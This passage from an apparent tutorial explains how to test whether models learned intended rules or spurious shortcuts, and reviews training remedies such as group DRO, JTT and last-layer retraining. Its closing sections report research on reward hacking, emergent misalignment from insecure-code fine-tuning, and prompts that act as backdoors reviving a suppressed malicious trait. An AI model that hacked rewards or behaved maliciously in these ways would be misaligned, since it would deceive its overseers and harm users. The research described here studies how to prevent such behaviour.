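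Both heads might learn coincident rules. Suppose that in the cow-and-camel training set, the cows also happen to be in brighter photographs. One head could learn to use the background and the other the brightness, and they would disagree about many photographs without either using the animal. Labels on the disputed photographs would then only select the better of two coincident rules. If the winning head is right on little more than half of them, that would be a warning sign, although 16 labels are too few to be sure. Even if the better head is right on 60% of disputed inputs, it would get more of the 16 right than its rival only about 72% of the time.

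A shared mistake is harder to detect. If both heads use the background to classify a certain kind of photograph, they agree on those photographs, so the ranking puts them near the bottom and nobody labels them. Labeling a random sample of undisputed inputs too therefore makes sense. The models can also share a bias that keeps any of them from learning the intended rule, and then no number of labels will select it. Giving the models different architectures or pretraining, as Benoit and colleagues suggest for future methods, might make this less likely.

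These methods train new models, but often the question is which rule an existing model learned. D-BAT could be adapted to this by keeping the existing model fixed and training a second model to disagree with it. A person would then look for what the inputs on which the two models disagree have in common. If most of them show cows on sand or camels on grass, the existing model may be labelling by the background, and the team can test this by showing it each animal on each background. If the inputs have nothing obvious in common, the team can still label them and use them as a test, but a wrong answer will not reveal which feature misled the model.

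## Running the test and reading its result

Once a team has a set of divergence cases, it runs the model on them and counts how often the answers match each rule. Si and colleagues define the *h-accuracy* of a model, for a candidate rule h, as the share of test inputs on which the model's answer matches h's. If there are two labels and every input is a divergence case, each answer matches exactly one of the two rules, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. For example, a model that scores 30% by the intended rule scores 70% by the coincident one.

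With three or more labels, a model can give an answer that matches neither rule, so the two accuracies can add up to less than 1. Merging the labels into two avoids this but changes the score for guessing. HANS, an entailment test made from templates, counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". A model that picked one of the three original labels at random would answer "non-entailment" two-thirds of the time and so score 67% on the divergence cases.

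### Guessing, mixing and favouring one answer

With two labels, a score of 50% can have at least three causes. The four kinds of film review in the star-rating example (A and D as controls, B and C as divergence cases) can distinguish them. The table gives the share of answers that match the intended rule.

| What the model does | A and D | B: positive opinion, low rating | C: negative opinion, high rating | B and C together |
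|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the opinion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the rating | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses each on half of the reviews | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The controls distinguish mixing from guessing, and the separate scores for B and C reveal a model that always answers "positive". On a test with only B cases, that model would have seemed to use the opinion. Si and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of both kinds of divergence case. They also adjusted the label probabilities, because language models can favour a label simply because it is common or recent in the prompt.

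Most real models fall somewhere between these rows. Suppose a model uses the intended rule on a share u of the items, uses the coincident rule on a share c, and guesses on the rest. Both rules give the right answer on a control, but only the intended rule does on a divergence case. So if C is the accuracy on controls and D the accuracy on divergence cases,

C = u + c + (1 − u − c)/2 and D = u + (1 − u − c)/2,

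which gives c = C − D and u = C + D − 1. A model that scores 90% on the controls and 40% on the divergence cases would be using the rating on 50% of the reviews and the opinion on 30%, and guessing on 20%. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that the model treats both kinds of item alike and uses no third rule.

Controls work best when they include both labels. In HANS, the correct label for every control is "entailment", which is also the label the overlap rules always produce. A model that labeled any short, repetitive pair of sentences "entailment" would get the same scores as one that checked for overlap.

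Comparing the two halves of HANS can still show whether a model uses a particular distinction. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every copy on HANS. When the premise was passive, the copies answered "entailment" to almost 100% of the pairs where it was correct and 99% of those where it was wrong. When the premise had two people joined by "and", the averages were 83% and 55%, so the copies made some use of the sentence structure.

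### When the model lacks the ability

A model that can't detect the intended feature may follow the coincident rule because it has no alternative, which is not a preference for the shortcut. Control items don't reveal this problem, because a model that can't detect opinions can still label A and D correctly from the rating.

A control task like those in MSGS, where only the intended feature predicts the label, shows whether a network can learn that feature. If the same kind of network succeeds at this task, its failure on the divergence cases reflects what it learned from the ambiguous training set. Si and colleagues left out smaller language models mainly because these often did no better than guessing on tasks such as entailment. A model that guesses could score 50% against any rival rule without preferring either rule.

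If the team can't retrain the model, it can remove the spurious feature instead, for example by testing the model on reviews that mention no rating. If the model labels those reviews correctly, it can detect opinions. A model that can't detect them may need different pretraining before more examples help.

### How many cases are enough

The score on a limited number of cases is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. If a share p of n independent answers follows a rule, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

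Suppose 140 of 200 answers follow the coincident rule. Then p is 0.70, the standard error is 0.032, and the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The model clearly follows the coincident rule more often than the intended one, but its true rate could be two-thirds or three-quarters. For a score near 50%, narrowing the interval to five points on either side takes about 385 cases.

This formula fails when all the answers agree. If all of 20 answers follow the intended rule, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 20 cases can't establish the rate exactly. It is better to find which true rates could easily have produced the result. If the true rate is r, the chance of 20 intended answers in a row is r^20, which is 5% when r is 0.86. So the model's true rate could still be as low as 86%.

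To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, the team needs enough cases, all answered correctly, for 0.95^n to fall below 5%, which means at least 59. To show that it is above 99%, the team needs 299. If one answer is wrong, the requirement for 95% rises from 59 cases to 93.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual formula on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. (The 86% figure is slightly higher because it allows the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end.)

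A language model's answers are often partly random, so a team may ask about each case several times. Ten answers to one case still count as one case. Miller advises averaging the answers for each case, then calculating the standard error across cases.

### Near-duplicates from one template

Different sentences from the same template aren't independent either. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The judge visited the actor" differ only in their nouns, so a model that misinterprets one will probably misinterpret the other. If the answers within a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation.

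For weaker correlations, *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives a formula from survey statistics. The *design effect* is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. The table applies this to 200 cases, 40 from each of five templates.

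| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 widens the interval around 70% from 64–76% to about 56–84%. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which has the same effect as losing almost nine-tenths of the questions.

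Such corrections need many groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and Bowyer and colleagues found that corrected intervals were also unreliable on small datasets. With five templates, it is better to report a score for each and spend any remaining time writing new templates instead of generating more sentences.

### Averages that hide the pattern

Separate scores also prevent a misreading of the overall average. For the three overlap rules, the 100 copies of BERT had average accuracies of 96–99% on the controls and only 5–28% on the divergence cases, which shows that they strongly favoured "entailment". Their average across all of HANS was about 57%, which could be mistaken for slightly better than guessing.

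Splitting the results into groups makes each score less reliable, because scores from small groups vary more by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and the test has 20 cases per group, there is about a 36% chance that at least one group will score 75% or less. A bad score in one group is therefore a reason to collect more cases of that kind before drawing a conclusion.

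In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues checked for this in ten models that classify skin conditions. The models' accuracies varied more on two skin types than overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could easily explain the variation for one type (p = 0.29, 437 images) but was less likely to explain it for the other (p = 0.03, 798 images).

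### One trained model is not enough

Training depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the *random seed* determines these choices, and changing it can change which rule the network learns.

McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer differed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%.

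Each copy answered 1,000 of these pairs. If the copies had differed only by independent chance on each pair, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.2 percentage points, but it was 17. The seed therefore changed how a copy treated the template as a whole. The seed mattered much less for passive sentences, where no copy scored above 4% on the divergence cases.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, attribute most instability of this kind to correlated examples. They trained several language models with ten seeds each. After adjusting for test-set size, they found that scores on one targeted test varied up to 27 times as much as scores on the ordinary test.

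The copies of BERT may also have learned different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 copies. The copies that did well on the word-overlap cases were in separate basins (regions of weight settings with low loss) from those that failed.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects elsewhere. They use the term *stress test* for a test of behaviour that a same-source test doesn't measure. In one case study, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

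Another case study used 100 versions of BERT that rate how similar two sentences are. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test used sentences about professions, such as "a doctor is walking", and measured how much more similar a model rated each one to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". For each model, the researchers correlated this difference with the share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others did. A model's accuracy on the main task only weakly predicted how much it relied on gender (the rank correlation was 0.21).

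These 100 models came from five pretraining runs, and the pretraining seed also affected the results. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports the same for Pythia, a family of language models with ten public runs at each of two sizes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among the smaller models and from 30% to 54% among the larger ones.

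Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones did not. But the study's measure was average agreement in next-word predictions, and two models could agree closely on ordinary text while differing on rare divergence cases.

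Some variation between seeds is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a sentence-pair task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that it would be 0.21 on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A team can check whether the differences between its seeds are real by splitting the divergence cases into two halves with different templates. If the same seeds do well on both halves, they probably are.

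Choosing a seed because it did well on one test set may not help on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured, on two test sets, how often a network's answer provably stayed the same under small changes to an image. The correlation between networks' scores on the two sets was always at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars.

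How many runs to test depends on the claim. If people will use one particular model, the team should test that model, and other seeds matter little. For a claim about a network design or training method, each run is a single observation. If 30% of runs learn the coincident rule, the chance that no tested run will show it is 17% with five runs and 3% with ten.

### Does one good result predict another?

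Zhou and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between scores on the standard entailment tests as training progressed, but mostly low correlations between those tests and the targeted ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that stress tests usually correlated weakly with one another across seeds, except for some pairs that tested the same ability.

In a December 2025 study, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent relationship between scores on different unfamiliar test sets. They tested each model at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and used each checkpoint's score on familiar data to predict its score on each unfamiliar set. They then measured whether checkpoints that scored higher than predicted on one set also tended to do so on another. This keeps general progress during training from making every pair of test sets look related.

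The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. Every test had at least one model that did well on it, but every model did poorly on at least one test. One 30-billion-parameter OPT model, fine-tuned on the entailment dataset SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. Guessing would score 50% on both.

The study covers only textual entailment. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so some of the differences between correlations may be noise. Still, the results agree with those from different seeds, and both sets are good reason not to generalise from one targeted test.

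A good score excludes only the rival rules that would have failed the test. For example, a film-review classifier that ignores star ratings might still just count opinion words. With chat models, training may also have changed the model's motive without changing its answers.

A bad score also does not prove that the classifier learned the named rival rule. With two labels, every wrong answer on a divergence case matches the rival's answer, whatever caused the error. A classifier that fails B and C might be responding to any high or low number, not just star ratings, which is why the star-rating example included the reviews that mention screen 9 and screen 2.

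### What to test next

| Result | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended rule on nearly all divergence cases, controls correct | The model doesn't rely on this rival in cases of this kind | Divergence cases for another rival |
| Follows the coincident rule on nearly all divergence cases, controls correct | The model uses this rival, or another rule that gives the same answers | Edit only the spurious feature, and compare with an irrelevant edit |
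| Follows each rule about half the time, controls correct | The model mixes the two rules | Vary the strength of each cue |
| Scores about 50% on both divergence cases and controls | The model is guessing or has trouble with the format | Simpler items, then the control task |
| Correct only when one particular label is the right answer | The model favours that label | A balanced set, with adjusted label probabilities |
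| Fails the control task | This kind of network can't learn the intended feature from these examples | The control task with more examples or different pretraining |
| Correct on most templates, wrong on one | A narrower rival rule, or chance if there are few cases | New templates with the same construction |
| Large, repeatable differences between seeds | The training process doesn't reliably determine the rule | More runs, and a direct test of the model that people will use |

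## Changing the training so that the intended rule is learned

When a test shows that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can often change the training so that the next model relies on it less. The remedies differ mostly in whether they require new labels, knowledge of which training examples are exceptions, or only a description of the unwanted behaviour.

### Adding labelled divergence cases

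The most direct remedy is to add training examples for which the intended and coincident rules give different labels. The number needed depends on the model. In one MSGS task, it was enough for these examples to make up 0.1% of RoBERTa-base's training set, but 5% was too few for Shah and colleagues' networks.

Labelling examples at random is a slow way to find divergence cases. If 5% of a collection of bird photographs have a mismatched background, 40 random photographs contain two divergence cases on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. Labelling another 320 adds only about 16 more divergence cases.

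In *active learning*, software chooses which examples a person should label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 40 labelled Waterbirds images. They then added the labels of the five images the network was least confident about, retrained it, and repeated this until they had added 320 labels. In a comparison run, they added random images instead.

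| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random labelling | Reduction in labels needed to match random labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Animals photographed by camera traps | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Is there a person in the photograph? | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

The average gain on the mismatched Waterbirds groups alone was 25 points. A smaller trial started with 32 labels and added 64 more, chosen one at a time. Accuracy averaged 85.6% with active selection and 69.9% with random selection.

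The software was given no information about backgrounds, but it still picked far more mismatched images than chance would. This is probably because the bird and the background push the network's score in opposite directions on those images, leaving it near the middle. The method works only if the network responds to both features. A network that used only the background would be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so the software would not select that image. This may be why active selection did not help, or even did harm, when Tamkin and colleagues used networks without pretraining. On Waterbirds, active selection with such a network merely selected more images with water in them.

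Even with pretraining, active selection did no better than random labelling on tissue samples and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used in pretraining. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) found that using a pretrained network usually made another selection method worse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In that experiment, though, the pretrained network only chose the images, and a different network was trained on them from scratch.

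Active selection is also limited to examples already in the collection. If every waterbird in it is on water, someone has to take or construct photographs of waterbirds on land.

### When every example has a group label

Some teams already have the divergence cases in their training data and know which ones they are. Ordinary training does little with this knowledge because it minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead:

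minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group g a weight q_g. At each step, it multiplies each q_g by e^(η × loss of g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then updates the network, counting each group in proportion to its weight.

Suppose group A contains the 95% of images with a matching background and group B contains the other 5%. The losses below are invented, and η is 1, large enough to make the changes easy to see.

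| Step | Loss of A | Loss of B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Weight moves to B while B has the higher loss, does not change when the losses are equal, and starts to move back when A has the higher loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is lower at step 1 (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.24) than at step 3 (0.45). Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, which is lower at step 3 (0.45) than at step 1 (1.00).

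The objective can fail when the network is large enough to memorise the training set, because every group's training loss, including the largest, then approaches zero even though the network may still get new exceptions wrong. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, the celebrity photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation, either by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by stopping training early. With the heavy penalty, group DRO scored 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. The penalty kept ordinary training from fitting every training example, and the small group's examples were the first it failed to fit.

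Because small groups are easier to memorise, they also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

A simpler method is *reweighting*, which samples every group equally often. On Waterbirds, it samples each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. In a comparison with more thorough tuning, reweighting scored 88.0% and group DRO scored 91.4%. On MNLI, with negation as the spurious feature, reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, and group DRO scored 77.7%. Fixed weights can overemphasise a rare group that is already easy, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change.

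Both methods need a group label for every training example, and training with only some of the labels can work poorly. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a version of group DRO that used partial labels did no better than ordinary training, which scored 60% on the smaller Waterbirds groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines features from the earlier layers into a score for each label. If those features represent the bird as well as the background, the fault may lie only in how the last layer weights them. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the background matched the bird in training and measured each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey backgrounds.

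| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions could classify birds once the background was removed. It therefore scored low on ordinary images because it relied heavily on the background, not because it could not recognise the birds.

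Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, is to train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set in which the groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label there, so using it would do little to improve the new layer's predictions. The new layer is a logistic regression, which takes minutes to train. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

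The balanced set should be separate from the original training data. A network that has memorised its training images produces features that already separate those images correctly, including the exceptions, so a new last layer has little to learn from them. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out images. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on another.

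All the Waterbirds networks had first been trained on ImageNet photographs, so they may already have been able to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit above something harder to classify. When the digit predicted every label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. With a new last layer, the networks could still classify the lower half of the image if it showed a second digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or truck, this worked well only when the training set had included some images whose digit didn't match the label. A network's earlier layers can still contain features it doesn't need, but this is less likely when the shortcut predicts every label and is much easier to learn than the intended feature.

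The method also has limits on ordinary photographs. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard a useful feature before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

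### Using an early model's mistakes

If nobody has labelled the groups in the training data, the mistakes of a partly trained model can point to the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this in a method known as JTT:

1. Train a model for a limited number of steps, and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model on the full training set, with several copies of each of those examples.

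The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained model would get every training example right, leaving no errors to collect. If training stopped when the model was using only the background, it would misclassify exactly the 240 Waterbirds images in which the bird and background don't match. With 19 copies of each, these images would make up half of the second training set.

In real datasets, the first model's mistakes also include blurred photographs and examples with wrong labels, and copying a wrong label many times teaches the second model the error. The right stopping point and number of copies depend on the dataset, and Liu and colleagues choose them by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. JTT therefore removes the need for most group labels, but not all. Without the validation labels it does much worse, as the earlier comparison with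 DivDis showed.

Across four datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

### The Waterbirds scores

The following scores are history. Kirichenko and colleagues collected them in 2022, and they include two methods not described above.

| Method | Group labels it needs | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
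|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute (predicts the missing group labels) | Validation set, for training and tuning | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | Not reported |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
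| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Training on the balanced subset improved worst-group accuracy by 14 points, even though it meant discarding at least 95% of the training data. The smallest group has 56 images, so a subset with four equal groups has at most 224.

The order of the top few methods means little, because a score near 90% on a group of 642 test images has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The score for ordinary training also depends on who tuned it, and was 60.0% and 63.7% in two of Sagawa and colleagues' comparisons. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 91.9%, so the best methods had removed most of the damage that the shortcut does to this score. By 2022, there was little room left for a new method to show an improvement on Waterbirds.

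In 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar examined why the methods succeed. They pointed out that JTT assumes networks learn spurious features faster than intended ones, and that last-layer retraining assumes they learn both. Neither assumption had a theoretical justification for networks that learn their own features. Their XOR proof supports the first assumption in one simple case. It gives less support to the second, because the network hardly learns XOR when exceptions become vanishingly rare, so a new last layer would have little information about XOR to use. Retraining the last layer should help more in their simulations with more exceptions, where some units did learn XOR.

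### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, can be used when the data come from several places or periods, called environments, and nobody has labelled the spurious feature. It aims to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. More exactly, the same final classifier, applied to these features, should be the best possible one in each environment.

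Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs from one region and 75% from another, and both kinds of bird are equally common. Given a water background, a classifier that uses only the background should answer "waterbird" with 95% confidence in the first region and 75% in the second. IRM rejects the background because the best classifier based on it differs between regions, whereas the best classifier based on the bird itself does not.

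This can fail if the background matches the label in 95% of photographs from both regions, because a rule based on the background then passes the test too. It can also fail if a large network memorises both sets of photographs. The network's loss is then close to zero in each region, so no other classifier could do much better, and the network passes the test whichever rule it uses on new photographs. Group DRO has the same difficulty with memorisation.

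Several spurious features can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose waterbird photographs also tend to be bright, and that brightness matches the label in 75% of photographs from the first region and 95% from the second, independently of the background. Neither cue is stable by itself. But suppose a model uses only the number of cues that point to "waterbird". When the two cues agree, they are right 98.3% of the time in both regions. When they disagree, "waterbird" and "landbird" are equally likely in both regions. The count therefore passes IRM's test even though it ignores the bird. Data from a third region could reveal the problem, but with more spurious features, a team may need many more regions.

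### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, reports that methods which reduce a model's use of one shortcut can increase its use of another. Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, in which networks used scale when colour was left out, suggest one reason. A network that can no longer rely on the easiest cue has more error left to remove, and using the next-easiest cue may remove it.

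Changing the mix of examples can also make the second cue more predictive. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, and brightness matches it in 79% of those images and 99% of the rest. Overall, brightness is right 80% of the time. If a team reweights the data so that half the images have a mismatched background, the background no longer predicts the label, but brightness is right 89% of the time. It is therefore worth checking again, after any reweighting, how well the other candidate features predict the label.

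### Inoculation prompting

Group methods are hard to apply when a language model picks up a bad trait along with the task during fine-tuning, because often every training example shows the trait and there are no exceptions to emphasise. With *inoculation prompting*, which two teams introduced in 2025, developers instead ask for the trait during training, for example by instructing the model to be malicious.

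The mechanism resembles deliberate gradient starvation. Suppose a model gives the malicious answer in a training example a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. In a logistic model, the push from each example is proportional to the remaining error, which the instruction reduces from 0.8 to 0.1. The instruction already accounts for most of the malice, so the pressure to build it into the weights is much weaker. The model still has to learn the task, because the instruction doesn't account for it.

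According to Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The misalignment there came from reward hacking, which means earning reward through flaws in the scoring. Riché and colleagues also list four drawbacks from earlier work:

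- The instruction must be able to bring out the trait. It does little for a model that refuses it or lacks the ability.
- In reinforcement learning, it can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies.
- It can suppress wanted traits along with the unwanted one.
- The trait may become conditional on the prompt instead of disappearing.

The last drawback arises because the data don't determine which feature of the prompt the trait is tied to. The rules "be malicious when told to" and "be malicious when the prompt mentions evil" fit the data equally well, and a test with an ordinary prompt can't distinguish them. In three setups, Riché and colleagues found that the trait could return when a prompt shared a keyword with the instruction, copied its sentence structure or even negated it, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." They call these prompts surprising backdoors.

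### Supplying the trait with an adapter

*Inoculation adapters* replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Riché and colleagues first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, hold it fixed, and train a second adapter on the task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because this training uses no instruction, the trait can't become tied to an instruction's wording.

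One setup used risky advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. Both traits can spread to new topics, so a method can't succeed just by preventing all spread. A KL penalty of the kind Soligo and colleagues used to obtain the narrow rule did worst overall across nine setups, perhaps because it also penalises the spread of wanted traits such as answering in French.

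In another setup, the training answers were in French, enciphered with a cipher that the model could not write on request. The aim was for the model to learn French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but models trained with the adapters learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

The basic adapter left no surprising backdoors in the three setups where inoculation prompting had created them. An automated search for other harmful prompts also found none beyond those the original model already had, which Riché and colleagues call weak evidence. Two controls support the proposed mechanism. An adapter with random weights had about the same effect as no adapter, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the basic adapter did.

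The basic adapter also weakened the wanted trait more than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when and how strongly to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait, but one of them created several clear backdoors. On average, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, but results varied so much between setups that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Removing a concept during training

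*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), finds directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of every activation that lies along those directions, so the model can't use the concept to fit the training examples. Someone has to identify the concept first, and removing it may also remove something the task needs.

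Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that tries to avoid both problems. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each adapted weight matrix, find the single direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights most.
3. Start again from the original model. At every training step, remove the part of the update that lies along that direction.

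If an update has a component of 3 along the stored direction and 1 along another, only the second component remains. The model keeps whatever it already had along the stored direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

The table compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The task score is the share of requests for which the model wrote insecure code, as it was trained to do.

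| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The 800 answers come from eight questions, each asked 100 times, so the zero is weak evidence about other questions.

In a much smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions reduced them only to 1.3%, but the resulting model followed the training task better. In the third experiment, fine-tuning on mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit moved a model's political answers to the right, and GRASP cut this drift by more than half. The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scoring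 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77, but both did worse than the original model, which scored 1.69.

### Three assumptions, and how they can fail

GRASP assumes that the strongest direction belongs to the shortcut and not to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately under three assumptions.

**The shortcut is coherent**, meaning that every training example pushes the weights in the same direction to produce it, though not always equally hard. The evidence cited for this is the finding that a single direction controls emergent misalignment. But Li, Dai and colleagues found almost unrelated directions for medical advice and insecure code, so a dataset that mixed the two might contain more than one shortcut direction. Some examples may also lack the shortcut. About 30% of the Reddit documents were politically neutral, which may be one reason some drift remained.

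**The task is complex.** The task's part of the update has to be spread over many directions, as when financial advice covers mortgages, pensions and tax. A narrow task may not meet this condition. If every example teaches the model to answer in one fixed format, the strongest direction could represent that format, and GRASP would remove what the developers wanted the model to learn.

**The shortcut is surprising.** The pretrained model must not already associate the shortcut with the task, so that learning it produces large updates. Hidden malicious intent behind ordinary coding requests meets this condition, but a link between nurses and women does not, because pretraining text already contains it. GRASP may therefore miss familiar stereotypes, which are among the shortcuts developers most want to remove.

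In the proof, the match between the strongest direction and the shortcut is at least

1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average strength of the shortcut's push, m is the overall strength of the task's push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut's push is five times as strong as the task's and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

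Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they then don't claim that the method has found a shortcut. But the three steps above remove the strongest direction whatever it represents. The researchers suggest that someone first inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing. That is sensible, but the method then still needs a person who knows what the model was meant to learn.

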